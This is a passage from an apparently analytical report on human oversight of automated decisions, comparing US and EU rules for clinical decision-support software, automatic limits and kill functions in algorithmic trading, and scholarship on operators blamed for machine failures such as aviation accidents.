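| 1. No images, signals or patterns | Passes if it uses separate test results; fails if it analyses hourly or continuous monitor readings | Passes, because it uses the diagnosis, allergies and separate test results |
| 2. Medical information | Passes on the same condition | Passes |
| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Fails, because it gives a specific diagnostic output | Passes, because it lists options |
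| 4. Independent review | Fails, because the nurse must act before there is time to check | Passes if it shows the guideline, the facts it matched and any missing data, and the doctor has time to read them |
| Result | Regulated | Exempt |

The FDA gives a sepsis alarm as an example of regulated software. Its examples of software that meets the first three criteria include a list of order options for adults with pneumonia symptoms. Such software must also meet the fourth criterion to be exempt, so a company that marketed the planning tool for patients already in septic shock would probably lose the exemption. Replacing the alarm with a silent score for the risk of sepsis in the next few hours would not avoid regulation either. The FDA will now leave alone some software that predicts future heart trouble, but it still regulates a prediction for the next 24 hours.

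The exempt tool leaves it to the clinician to notice the emergency. There is good reason to regulate a tool that detects emergencies itself. Clinicians can check a recommendation, but when the tool misses an emergency, they have no alert to check. When University of Michigan researchers tested a widely used sepsis model in 2021, it missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. Doctors could not have discovered this by reviewing alerts one by one, because it takes data on many patients. A regulator can demand that data before the product goes on sale.

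### The European route

EU law has no matching exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with III the highest. Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in at least class IIa. The software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The planning tool would therefore probably be a regulated device in Europe, and both sepsis products could be in class III on a literal reading of Rule 11.

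From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the device before sale. The AI Act treats an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs this assessment, so the manufacturer must satisfy both the MDR on safety and performance and the AI Act on human oversight, among other things. The EU therefore requires that clinicians be able to check the software, whereas in the US their ability to check it can exempt the software from regulation.

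Manufacturers wanted to avoid this double regime. The industry association MedTech Europe preferred to apply the AI requirements through the MDR alone, according to its *AI Act deal lands* (2026). The European Commission's health department proposed going further and taking AI medical devices out of the high-risk rules, unless the Commission later brought them back, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*. On 7 May 2026, EU lawmakers reached a deal that exempted some industrial AI but kept medical devices in. Medical device manufacturers got an extra year to comply, until August 2028, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains.

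In December 2025 the Commission proposed an MDR reform that would relax the classification of certain devices, and lawmakers were still debating it in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. If the reform moved an AI tool down to class I, it would generally leave the AI Act's high-risk category too, because it would no longer need a notified body.

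### Software that acts without a clinician's review

Regulators have let some software make medical decisions alone. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens adults with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or returning for another test in 12 months. No doctor interprets the photographs first. In a trial with 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and about 90 per cent of those without it.

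IDx-DR could not qualify for the decision-support exemption because it analyses images. The case for letting it work alone is that many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations, and a family doctor usually lacks the training to read a retinal photograph, so requiring that doctor's approval would add little expertise. The FDA relied instead on evidence gathered in advance about the narrow task of detecting one disease, with one model of camera, in patients with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A specialist will catch a false alarm, but a patient whose disease the software misses may have to wait for the next year's test.

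Prescription renewal is a newer exception. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system can issue them alone. A renewal is simpler than a first prescription because a doctor has already chosen the drug, and a slow renewal can leave a patient without it. But a doctor handling a renewal may notice that the patient's kidneys have got worse or that the patient no longer needs the drug.

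It is unclear how federal device law applies to such systems. Covington notes that the FDA's 2026 guidance does not address AI-generated renewals. In October, US and UK regulators were still working on rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026).

### Insurers and medical necessity

American health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets them use AI for this but does not let the AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Arizona passed a law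 in 2025 that requires an insurer's medical director to review denials individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

These laws mainly restrict refusals. A mistaken approval costs the insurer money, but a mistaken refusal may leave someone untreated, so it makes sense to let software speed up approvals and to require a person to make refusals.

But a licensed reviewer can approve a refusal without properly considering it. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months through a system that flagged them for denial, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. California's duty to consider the patient's history would rule out such a short review, but to enforce that duty an inspector would need records of what the reviewer opened and for how long.

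### Whether clinicians will check the reasons

The main objection to the US exemption is that it assumes clinicians will review the software's reasoning, when a busy doctor may glance at a recommendation and accept it. The fourth criterion depends on what the software is *intended* to enable, so a developer can meet it even if no doctor opens the explanation. The FDA adds only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether users can review the software's reasoning. DocNotes' *Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a blog post, calls the principle sound but warns that explanations will vary in quality and that automation bias is real. Even Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise manufacturers and think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, see possible risks to patients from risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

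Longer explanations might not help doctors. In 2022 the FDA wanted software or its labelling to describe the algorithm's logic, the datasets and the validation. Its 2026 guidance still covers the data and the clinical studies, but the FDA now accepts a summary of the general approach and warns against "information overload". A doctor is more likely to read three relevant lines than ten pages. But the developer chooses those lines and may leave out the detail that would have raised a doubt.

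Defenders of the exemption can reply that doctors have always relied on memory, colleagues and textbooks, none of which the FDA reviewed. A doctor who skims the explanation of a drug-interaction warning is still better off than one who gets no warning. The exemption also excludes much of the software that is hardest to review, including programs that interpret images or continuous signals and software for urgent decisions. The government can bring an exempt function back under device law if it finds the function reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. And clinicians can still be sued for malpractice over their decisions.

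This reply is convincing for software that finds a published guideline or flags a known interaction, because the doctor can check the source in a minute or two. It is much less convincing for a statistical model that recommends one treatment, because the doctor can read how the developer built the model and still be unable to tell whether its answer is right for this patient. Since January 2026, more of these models have been able to reach clinics without FDA review. Trials can measure how often clinicians catch such a model's mistakes, but a developer does not have to run one before relying on the exemption.

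## The case for automatic limits under human supervision, from algorithmic trading

A doctor who doubts a software recommendation can usually take a minute to check it. In the same minute a trading algorithm can send tens of thousands of orders, far more than anyone could read. European trading law therefore relies first on automatic limits that people set in advance. It then requires people to supervise the algorithm within those limits and to decide whether it may restart after a limit has switched it off.

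Suppose an algorithm is meant to buy 500 shares at €20 each, an order worth €10,000, but a fault makes it repeat the order 1,000 times a second. EU rules require an alert within five seconds, by which time the firm may have sent €50 million of orders. If the trader then takes 30 seconds to understand the alert and stop the algorithm, the total reaches €350 million. Even if the trader takes only five seconds, it reaches €100 million. A limit that disables the algorithm after 50 repeats stops it within a twentieth of a second, when the orders total €500,000.

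Automatic limits have other advantages over a person's reactions. A firm can set them in advance, when markets are calm, with advice from risk staff whose bonuses do not depend on the strategy. A trader who has to halt a profitable algorithm on the spot, by contrast, has a reason to wait. Fatigue and automation bias do not weaken a limit. And because limits apply to orders regardless of the reasoning behind them, a firm can cap the losses from a machine-learning model that nobody can fully explain.

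But a limit catches only what somebody thought to measure. An order of normal size and price can still be a mistake or part of an attempt to manipulate the market, so the law also requires human supervision.

### From authorisation to launch

Article 17 of MiFID II, a directive on investment firms and markets, is the basic EU rule and is set out in *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*. Firms that trade by algorithm must have effective risk controls, so that their systems have enough capacity, stay within suitable limits and do not send erroneous orders or help create a disorderly market. RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016 supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU* (2016), gives the details. Both have applied since January 2018.

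Under RTS 6, the firm with the share-buying algorithm must first test it outside live trading, to check that it does not behave in unintended ways and keeps working in a stressed market. A person designated by senior management must then authorise its deployment and every substantial update (Article 5). The firm must record each material change to the software, including when it was made, who made it and who approved it. The approval covers the algorithm as a whole, so nobody needs to approve its individual orders.

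Before launch, the firm also sets limits on the number of securities the algorithm may trade, the number of exchanges it may use, the price, value and number of its orders, and the positions it may build up (Article 8). According to the preamble, these limits should be cautious and monitoring should be closer at the start, even if the algorithm has already worked well elsewhere. An algorithm that trades without disruption on a busy exchange may move prices sharply on a quiet one.

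Once a year the firm must assess its algorithms, its governance and its compliance with Article 17 (Article 9). The risk management function writes the report, internal audit checks it if the firm has one, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies listed in the report.

The yearly assessment includes stress tests at twice the firm's highest message count and twice its highest trading volume of the previous six months (Article 10). These tests reveal little about whether an algorithm trades sensibly, because a system that can handle more messages can also send more bad orders. They matter for oversight mainly because the firm must test its limits, monitoring and kill functionality under the same load, and it is most likely to need these controls on an exceptionally busy day.

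### Limits on every order

Article 15 requires four kinds of pre-trade control. RTS 6 leaves the numbers to the firm, so the figures here are only illustrations.

- A *price collar* blocks or cancels orders outside a set price range. With a collar of 3 per cent around €20, the algorithm could not bid €25.
- A *maximum order value* of €50,000 would stop an order for 5,000 of the €20 shares.
- A *maximum order volume* caps the number of shares. It matters most for very cheap ones, because a million shares at one cent each cost only €10,000 but may be more than the market trades in a day.
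- A *maximum message limit* caps how many orders, changes and cancellations the firm sends, so that a faulty program cannot flood an exchange.

None of these would necessarily stop the faulty algorithm in the example quickly, because each of its orders has a normal price and size. For such cases, Article 15 requires a throttle, which counts how many times a strategy has run and disables the trading system after a set number of repeats. The system stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

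The throttle changes what happens if people do nothing. A running algorithm keeps trading unless someone intervenes, so the trader is on the loop. Once the throttle stops it, the algorithm sends no more orders until someone restarts it, which puts a person in the loop for that decision. The law therefore requires human approval at a point when there is time to investigate.

Sometimes a limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, such as an unusually large purchase for a pension fund. Article 15(6) lets the firm override the limit for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the order and a designated individual must authorise it, so the trader cannot approve it alone.

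### Monitoring and the kill function

Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk function to monitor it in real time. In the text that the European Commission adopted in July 2016, the list of monitors could be read as a choice, which might have allowed the trader to monitor alone. The published version, in *Resilience of trading systems*, makes the second monitor mandatory by inserting an "and" after the trader.

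RTS 6 requires that risk and compliance staff have enough authority to challenge the trading staff, because a second person monitoring trading is useful only if the trader has to listen. Firms must also periodically test their emergency contact arrangements, including those for outside trading hours, so that people with the right authority can reach each other in time.

If the limits and the monitoring both fail to contain a problem, the firm can use its kill functionality to cancel its unexecuted orders (Article 12). Compliance staff must have access to it or be in contact at all times with someone who does. ESMA does not insist on a single button, but for a firm with one unified system it suggests a button at the highest level together with gradual procedures, because cancelling every order at once can itself disturb a market. Cancelling orders does not undo trades that have already gone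 through.

### Hard blocks, soft blocks and retrained models

In May 2022 a mistaken order by a Citigroup trader set off a brief crash in Nordic share prices. ESMA and national regulators later jointly examined firms' pre-trade controls, and in February 2026 ESMA published a supervisory briefing based partly on their findings. The briefing describes what national regulators should look for when they inspect firms, but it does not bind the firms themselves.

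The briefing distinguishes between two kinds of pre-trade control: *hard blocks*, which are limits the individual trader cannot override, and *soft blocks*, which are warnings the trader can dismiss. ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as strongly recommended, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Soft blocks are useful for orders that are unusual but often legitimate. If the firm in the example had a soft block at €30,000 and a hard block at €50,000, a trader could confirm a €40,000 order after a second look but could not send one for €100,000.

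Traders should not set their own hard blocks. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, says that the procedure for setting them should involve at least the trading, risk management and compliance functions, and that firms should write the limits into the algorithm's code where possible. ESMA also expects firms to justify their limits with data and to keep statistics on how often each one triggers. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* says that firms also need cumulative checks, because an algorithm could otherwise get a very large order past the limits by splitting it into smaller ones.

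Many firms buy their algorithms from suppliers that no financial regulator supervises. The briefing confirms that the firm is still "fully and solely responsible" for them. As CMS explains, the firm must be able to monitor, suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. Otherwise, the firm could be liable for an algorithm it could not switch off.

A firm must also retest an algorithm after a material change, which the briefing defines as any modification that may alter its behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Retraining a machine-learning model on new data seems to qualify, because it can change how the model trades even if nobody edits the code. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* notes the risk that small changes add up to a material one that nobody has tested. If a model updates itself every night, comparing today's version with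 yesterday's may never show a material change, so the firm would do better to compare it with the last version it tested.

ESMA expects firms to consider AI in their yearly self-assessments and when they set their limits, and to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. The AI Act adds little to this for now. It does not classify trading as a high-risk use, so its Article 14 on human oversight does not apply. ESMA notes that the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review.

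### When a trader approves each order

Under the briefing, a firm cannot avoid these rules by having a trader approve every order. The briefing, available from the Dutch regulator AFM, defines trading as algorithmic if a computer algorithm determines any individual parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even when a human intervenes. The definition excludes only the routing of orders and the processing of finished trades.

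This is nearly the opposite of the US approach to medical software, where a professional's ability to review a recommendation can exempt the software from device regulation. The difference makes sense because a trader who approves 200 orders an hour has 18 seconds for each and may well miss an extra zero, while an automatic limit on order size will catch it every time. Applying the limits to approved orders as well adds little work and protects against careless approval.

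ESMA's *Algorithmic trading* (2017) says that using software only to alert a trader to an opportunity is not algorithmic trading, as long as the execution is not algorithmic either. If a program reports that a share looks cheap, and the trader decides how many to buy and at what price and enters the order by hand, the rules on algorithmic trading do not apply. They do apply if the program proposes 500 shares at €20 and the trader clicks "accept", or if the trader makes the decision but lets a second program choose when to buy.

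The preamble to RTS 6 does exempt an algorithm from the testing requirements if it only makes investment decisions and people execute its orders by non-automated means. A person placing each order will slow a faulty algorithm to human speed, so there is less need to test how it behaves in a fast market.

### The US market access rule

The United States reached a similar position earlier by regulating brokers' access to the market. Some brokers used to let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any checks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended this with Rule 15c3-5, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010). A broker with market access must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look like errors or duplicates. These controls must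 be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, and the chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule.

The rule covers every order that passes through the broker's connection, so the SEC did not need to define an algorithm or decide how much human involvement would exempt an order. The EU has moved some way towards this approach. Brokers that give clients direct access must pass the clients' orders through their own pre-trade controls, and ESMA now considers it good practice to apply such controls to non-algorithmic trading too.

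Unlike Rule 15c3-5, RTS 6 requires a cautious launch, an alert within a set number of seconds and a kill function, although US regulators address some of these matters in guidance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, requires the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms to register and qualify as securities traders. RTS 6 requires firms to employ people with the right skills but leaves firms to define and test those skills.

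Neither approach prevents a firm from setting its limits badly. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force in 2012, when the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists failures that the regulator's examiners still find. Some firms set unreasonable limits for their type of business, or exempt certain kinds of order from the price checks. Some raise a client's credit limit for the day without making sure it comes down again. Others let an exchange choose the limits for them, or run several separate control systems and never add up one client's activity across them.

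FINRA also describes good practice for soft blocks. Firms give staff written steps to follow when a warning appears, staff record why they released the order, and a supervisor separately reviews those reasons. This makes a carelessly released order easier to detect, but only after it is too late to stop it.

### How well firms comply

The best recent evidence on compliance comes from Britain, which kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, examined principal trading firms, which trade mainly with their own money. It covered ten firms of different sizes and found that their compliance varied significantly, as Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports. Governance and the quality of the yearly self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous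 review in 2018.

Reed Smith's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* summarises the weaknesses, which included incomplete or outdated documents, inconsistent records of testing and too few resources for detecting market abuse. Technical knowledge in compliance teams varied, and it was sometimes unclear who was responsible for a trading control. These last two weaknesses are serious. If nobody is responsible for a price limit, nobody is likely to revise it when the market changes, and a compliance officer who does not understand an algorithm is poorly placed to challenge the trader who runs it.

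The FCA gave the firms individual feedback. In two cases it also required an attestation, a formal statement that the firm had made or would make the necessary improvements (FCA, *Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

Ten firms are a small sample, and the regulator mostly checked whether they had the required arrangements, not how often the limits stopped a bad order or let one through. The trigger statistics that ESMA wants firms to collect could help to measure this, but a limit may never trigger either because the algorithm has sent no bad orders or because the limit is far too high. A firm can tell which by replaying known errors against the limit and seeing whether it would have blocked them.

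*Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, a study based on 2021 interviews with 19 practitioners, lists generous limits among the main threats to the controls, along with fatigue, complacency, cost pressure and reliance on outside expertise. The interviewees included three regulators and senior staff at trading firms. Most of the firms had made a serious effort to follow RTS 6 and supported its aims. The interviewees came from the researcher's own professional network, which may have favoured people who take the rules seriously.

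Traders complain when a tight limit blocks a sound order, because they lose a profit that day. A loose limit causes no trouble until a serious fault occurs, which may never happen, so there is pressure to loosen limits. In the earlier example, raising the throttle from 50 repeats to 20,000 would still satisfy a rule that only requires a throttle, but the algorithm could then send €200 million of orders before it stopped.

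### Cost and self-assessment

Critics say RTS 6 is expensive to comply with, which favours large firms because they can spread the cost over more trading. Some also think legislators underestimated the burden on firms with simple algorithms that only execute clients' orders. When ESMA consulted the industry, a minority of respondents wanted the law to distinguish simple algorithms from complex ones. Most preferred the existing definition, and ESMA kept it.

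The objection is stronger against the paperwork than against the limits. A cap on order size is cheap to run and as useful for a simple algorithm as for a complex one, since an order with an extra zero does the same damage in either case. A full yearly validation is harder to justify for a program that only splits orders into smaller pieces. RTS 6 partly allows for this by adjusting many duties to the nature, scale and complexity of the business, although a small firm may need to pay for advice on how much it can leave out.

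A more serious objection is that firms largely assess themselves. Regulators do not have the staff to inspect every algorithm, so they depend on tests the firms design and reports the firms write. In ESMA's consultation, practitioners said that the stress tests produced artificial results and that a lack of guidance had made the self-assessments too varied to be much use to regulators. Some wanted a team independent of the developers to do the testing. Earlier interviews in Germany, whose 2013 law on high-frequency trading inspired much of RTS 6, found that some small firms openly failed to comply because they did not understand the algorithms they had bought.

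Defenders can point out that a trading firm usually loses its own money first when an algorithm fails, which gives it a strong reason to test honestly. The firm's risk staff and auditors have to check the traders' work, and Article 17 lets the regulator demand details of a firm's strategies, limits and tests at any time. An outside inspector would also struggle to keep up with algorithms that change every week.

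This defence works for faults that would ruin the firm. It is weaker where most of the harm falls on others, as when an algorithm makes a steady profit but occasionally disrupts the market. The firm's own interest then does not lead it to set a tight enough limit, so the regulator has good reason to examine the numbers as well as the documents.

### Limits for a whole market

Firms' algorithms can do damage together even if every firm sets sensible limits. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and then mostly recovered. According to the US regulators' joint report, a fund had started a program to sell 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another,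 which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Limits on the price and size of single orders would have had little effect, because the program sold in small pieces at the market price.

Rules for individual firms can solve part of this problem. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their risk limits as the effect of their orders on the market changes, and FINRA recommends comparing orders with a security's average daily volume. Either measure might have slowed the fund's program. But no firm can know what all the others are about to do, and a limit that works for one seller may be much too loose when 50 firms sell at once.

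The main answer to this problem is a *circuit breaker*, an automatic halt that an exchange applies to everyone. In the Flash Crash, the futures exchange's system paused trading for five seconds. Soon after trading resumed, prices stopped falling and began to recover. US exchanges now halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. These halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A separate mechanism pauses individual shares whose prices move too far too fast.

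MiFID II requires each European exchange to be able to halt or restrict trading when prices move sharply, and ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) includes a new technical standard for these mechanisms. RTS 6 connects them with supervision inside trading firms by requiring each firm's monitoring system to alert staff when one of its algorithms triggers a circuit breaker. A five-second halt gives other algorithms time to return with offers to buy, but people need minutes to find out what has happened and decide whether to keep trading.

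Circuit breakers can also make a fall worse if investors sell early for fear of being shut out. China introduced one in January 2016 that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The regulator suspended the breaker after it closed the market twice in its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. The thresholds were so close together that the first pause gave investors a reason to sell before the market reached the second.

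## The objection that oversight duties blame people who lack control

Critics argue that oversight duties can make the person overseeing a machine take the blame for failures that someone else could have prevented more easily. Other people designed the machine and decided to use it, and the pilot, doctor or clerk who oversees it may have only seconds to notice a fault. This objection is harder for a trading firm to make when a regulator fines it for setting a limit too high, because the firm chose the limit.

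### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can become a *moral crumple zone*, a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, while the operator protects the machine's reputation by absorbing the blame. This can happen without anyone planning it.

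At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and water drained out of the system. The control room instruments gave the operators a false picture, so they thought there was too much water and shut off emergency pumps that were cooling the reactor. Part of the core melted. Managers had also put up with a clogged pipe for weeks because they did not want to shut the reactor down. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public explanation stopped with them, even though designers and managers had determined what the operators could see.

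She finds the same pattern in American news coverage of Air France 447, the Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. Reporters led with the pilots' confusion and mentioned only later in the story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

Elish's argument concerns regulators as well as journalists. Regulators certify an autopilot as a piece of equipment, and it meets the standard if it gives the pilot enough time to take over when something goes wrong. If a pilot who has been watching screens for an hour then takes over badly, the autopilot has still met the standard, so only the pilot can have failed. Elish proposes certifying how the person and the machine work together. The US rules on cockpit equipment in large aircraft already do some of this, but they still treat the handover mainly as a matter of timing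 and warnings.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians repeated the treatment because the display indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. Newspapers and plaintiffs blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that the public heard about the overdoses almost two years after the first one, when investigators had already found the software fault, and that the technicians could not have known about the fault. Operators are more likely to be blamed after a sudden, well-publicised accident in which they had some information but not enough.

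Elish writes about perceived blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. But she thinks perceptions can influence accident reports and, through them, the law.

### Autopilots in court

An earlier paper, *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015), looked at legal liability directly. When lawsuits over autopilots began in the 1950s, American courts fitted the cases into existing law and concentrated on pilots and airlines, although one might have expected designers to take on more of the liability as autopilots took over more of the flying.

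Pilots could lose these cases even if they had not used the autopilot. After a small aircraft crashed in the wake of a jet, a court found in 1975 that the pilot had caused the accident by not engaging the autopilot and by misusing other instruments. Manufacturers had better defences. In a 1962 case, relatives of crash victims argued that the crew had accidentally turned off part of the autopilot because the switch had no guard. The manufacturer, Bendix, won because its manual warned about the switch. Manufacturers sometimes lost when there was physical evidence of a malfunction, but a crash usually destroys such evidence. Two aviation lawyers told Elish and Hwang that plaintiffs now very rarely win against autopilot makers.

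The paper calls the operator a "liability sponge" and proposes extending accountability to the people who design the software and controls. It also questions the time regulators allow for a takeover. FAA guidance for small aircraft assumes a pilot who recognises an autopilot malfunction will start to correct it within three seconds in cruise, or one second on approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no study that supported either figure.

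However, the defendants in the early cases were typically airlines. An airline chooses its aircraft, maintains them and trains the crew, so it has far more control over an autopilot than a pilot does. In a 1968 case, a passenger was hurt when an autopilot malfunctioned a day after the airline had replaced a part in it. An appeal court required the airline to prove that it could not have prevented the accident, which seems fair. The history shows that designers were seldom held liable, but it does not show that pilots were usually held liable instead.

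### Oversight that excuses a bad tool

Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, raises a more basic objection. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on tools such as risk scores for criminal defendants. Some of these policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, some emphasise an official's discretion to depart from the machine's advice, and some require "meaningful" human input without defining it.

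Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. When American judges overrule risk scores, they often do so to detain people whose scores favored release, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

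If human overseers cannot reliably correct a tool's errors, promising oversight does harm by making faulty tools easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green replies that a score is useless if it is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, judges will not reliably correct its errors.

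Oversight also moves blame down the hierarchy. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible than the officers who used the system.

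Green's remedy is to make institutions justify a tool before they use it. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and give evidence that the tool is reliable and that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the report, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. Green would let a reliable algorithm decide mostly by itself where little discretion is needed. People would decide without the algorithm where it is unreliable and the decision needs a lot of discretion.

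Some of the evidence is less bleak. Green cites a child welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes, and experiments in which people did better after making their own preliminary decision. But his argument about adoption does not depend on how well people perform. Even a perfect reviewer would only correct a tool's mistakes, and Green believes that some tools, such as facial recognition for police, would be unjust even if they made no mistakes.

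### Adding a human to fix a machine

*Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), criticises how lawmakers combine people and machines, without taking a side on which should make a particular decision. Since 1951, when the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each did well, designers have often divided work between what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", or MABA-MABA. Lawmakers fall into the *MABA-MABA trap* when they respond to a weakness in an algorithm, such as inflexibility, by adding a person who is supposed to be flexible.

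A person's abilities change with the job. A caseworker who is flexible when handling a whole case may become bored, deferential or out of practice when checking a machine's conclusions. The process can then take as long as it would with a person alone and still be as rigid as the program.

Adding a person can still help. A Michigan agency used a program to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud, and an audit later found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The comparison is rough because the reviewers may have seen different kinds of cases, but it suggests that human review can prevent many mistakes and still leave a tool unfit for use.

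Crootof and colleagues also show how the trap leads to misplaced blame. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone steering system into manual mode without knowing that this removed some safeguards. The crew then accidentally transferred steering between stations, and the notice showing which station had control was in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, but he later pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of dereliction of duty. The Navy also committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

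Crootof and colleagues would regulate the person and the machine as one system, as the US already does in parts of the railway and nuclear industries. Lawmakers would first specify the person's role. The paper lists nine possible roles, including correcting errors, giving reasons, slowing the process down and taking liability. A reviewer needs time and information to correct errors but not to take liability, and a reviewer whose only role is to take liability is the most likely to become a moral crumple zone.

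The 2021 draft of the EU AI Act has been used as an example of what not to do. The final Act goes further by requiring deployers to ensure that overseers have competence, training and authority.

### Who answered for air accidents

Boeing at first blamed the pilots for the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Investigators then found a design flaw in an automatic flight-control system, and prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about the system. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in a deal that deferred prosecution. About $1.77 billion was for airlines, $500 million was for the victims' families and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. Later that year Boeing accepted civil liability to the families of those killed in the second crash.

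The Justice Department decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then offered to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute in return for about $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending, including $444.5 million more for the families. The judge dismissed the charge that November, although he doubted that this served the public interest.

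Prosecutors charged only one individual over the crashes, Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot who had dealt with the FAA on training. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. In a separate case about misleading investors, Boeing's former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million and the company paid $200 million, both without admitting wrongdoing.

The airline pilots did not take the legal blame for the 737 MAX crashes, and Boeing paid heavily. Initially blaming pilot error may still have done harm, because airlines kept flying the plane for more than four months between the crashes.

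French prosecutors also pursued Airbus and Air France for involuntary manslaughter over the crash of Air France 447, in which the pilots died. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies. It found that Airbus had been negligent in replacing the sensors and informing airlines, and Air France in informing its pilots. But the judges were not certain that this negligence had caused the crash, and criminal law requires that certainty. They did find the companies liable under civil law, where it was enough that better information might have given the crew a chance to avoid the accident. The Paris Court of Appeal retried the case in autumn 2025, and prosecutors asked for convictions, which they had not done at the first trial. The court set its judgment for 21 May 2026. At both trials the judges had to examine what the companies did about a known fault over several months, as well as what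 the pilots did in the last few minutes.

Another Paris court did convict an airline in September 2026. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that it fined the Spanish company Swiftair €225,000 for manslaughter over an Air Algérie flight that crashed in the Sahel in 2014 with 116 people on board. The court convicted the company even though accident investigators had found that the crew did not switch on the engines' ice protection. The fine was the legal maximum, according to allAfrica's *Crash du vol Air Algérie en 2014* (2026), but it was less than €2,000 for each person who died, so the deterrent effect must come mostly from the conviction itself.

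After the Überlingen collision, public blame and legal blame fell on different people. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the crash killed the controller who had been on duty. Three years later a Swiss court convicted four managers at the controller's employer of negligent homicide over arrangements that had left him working alone.

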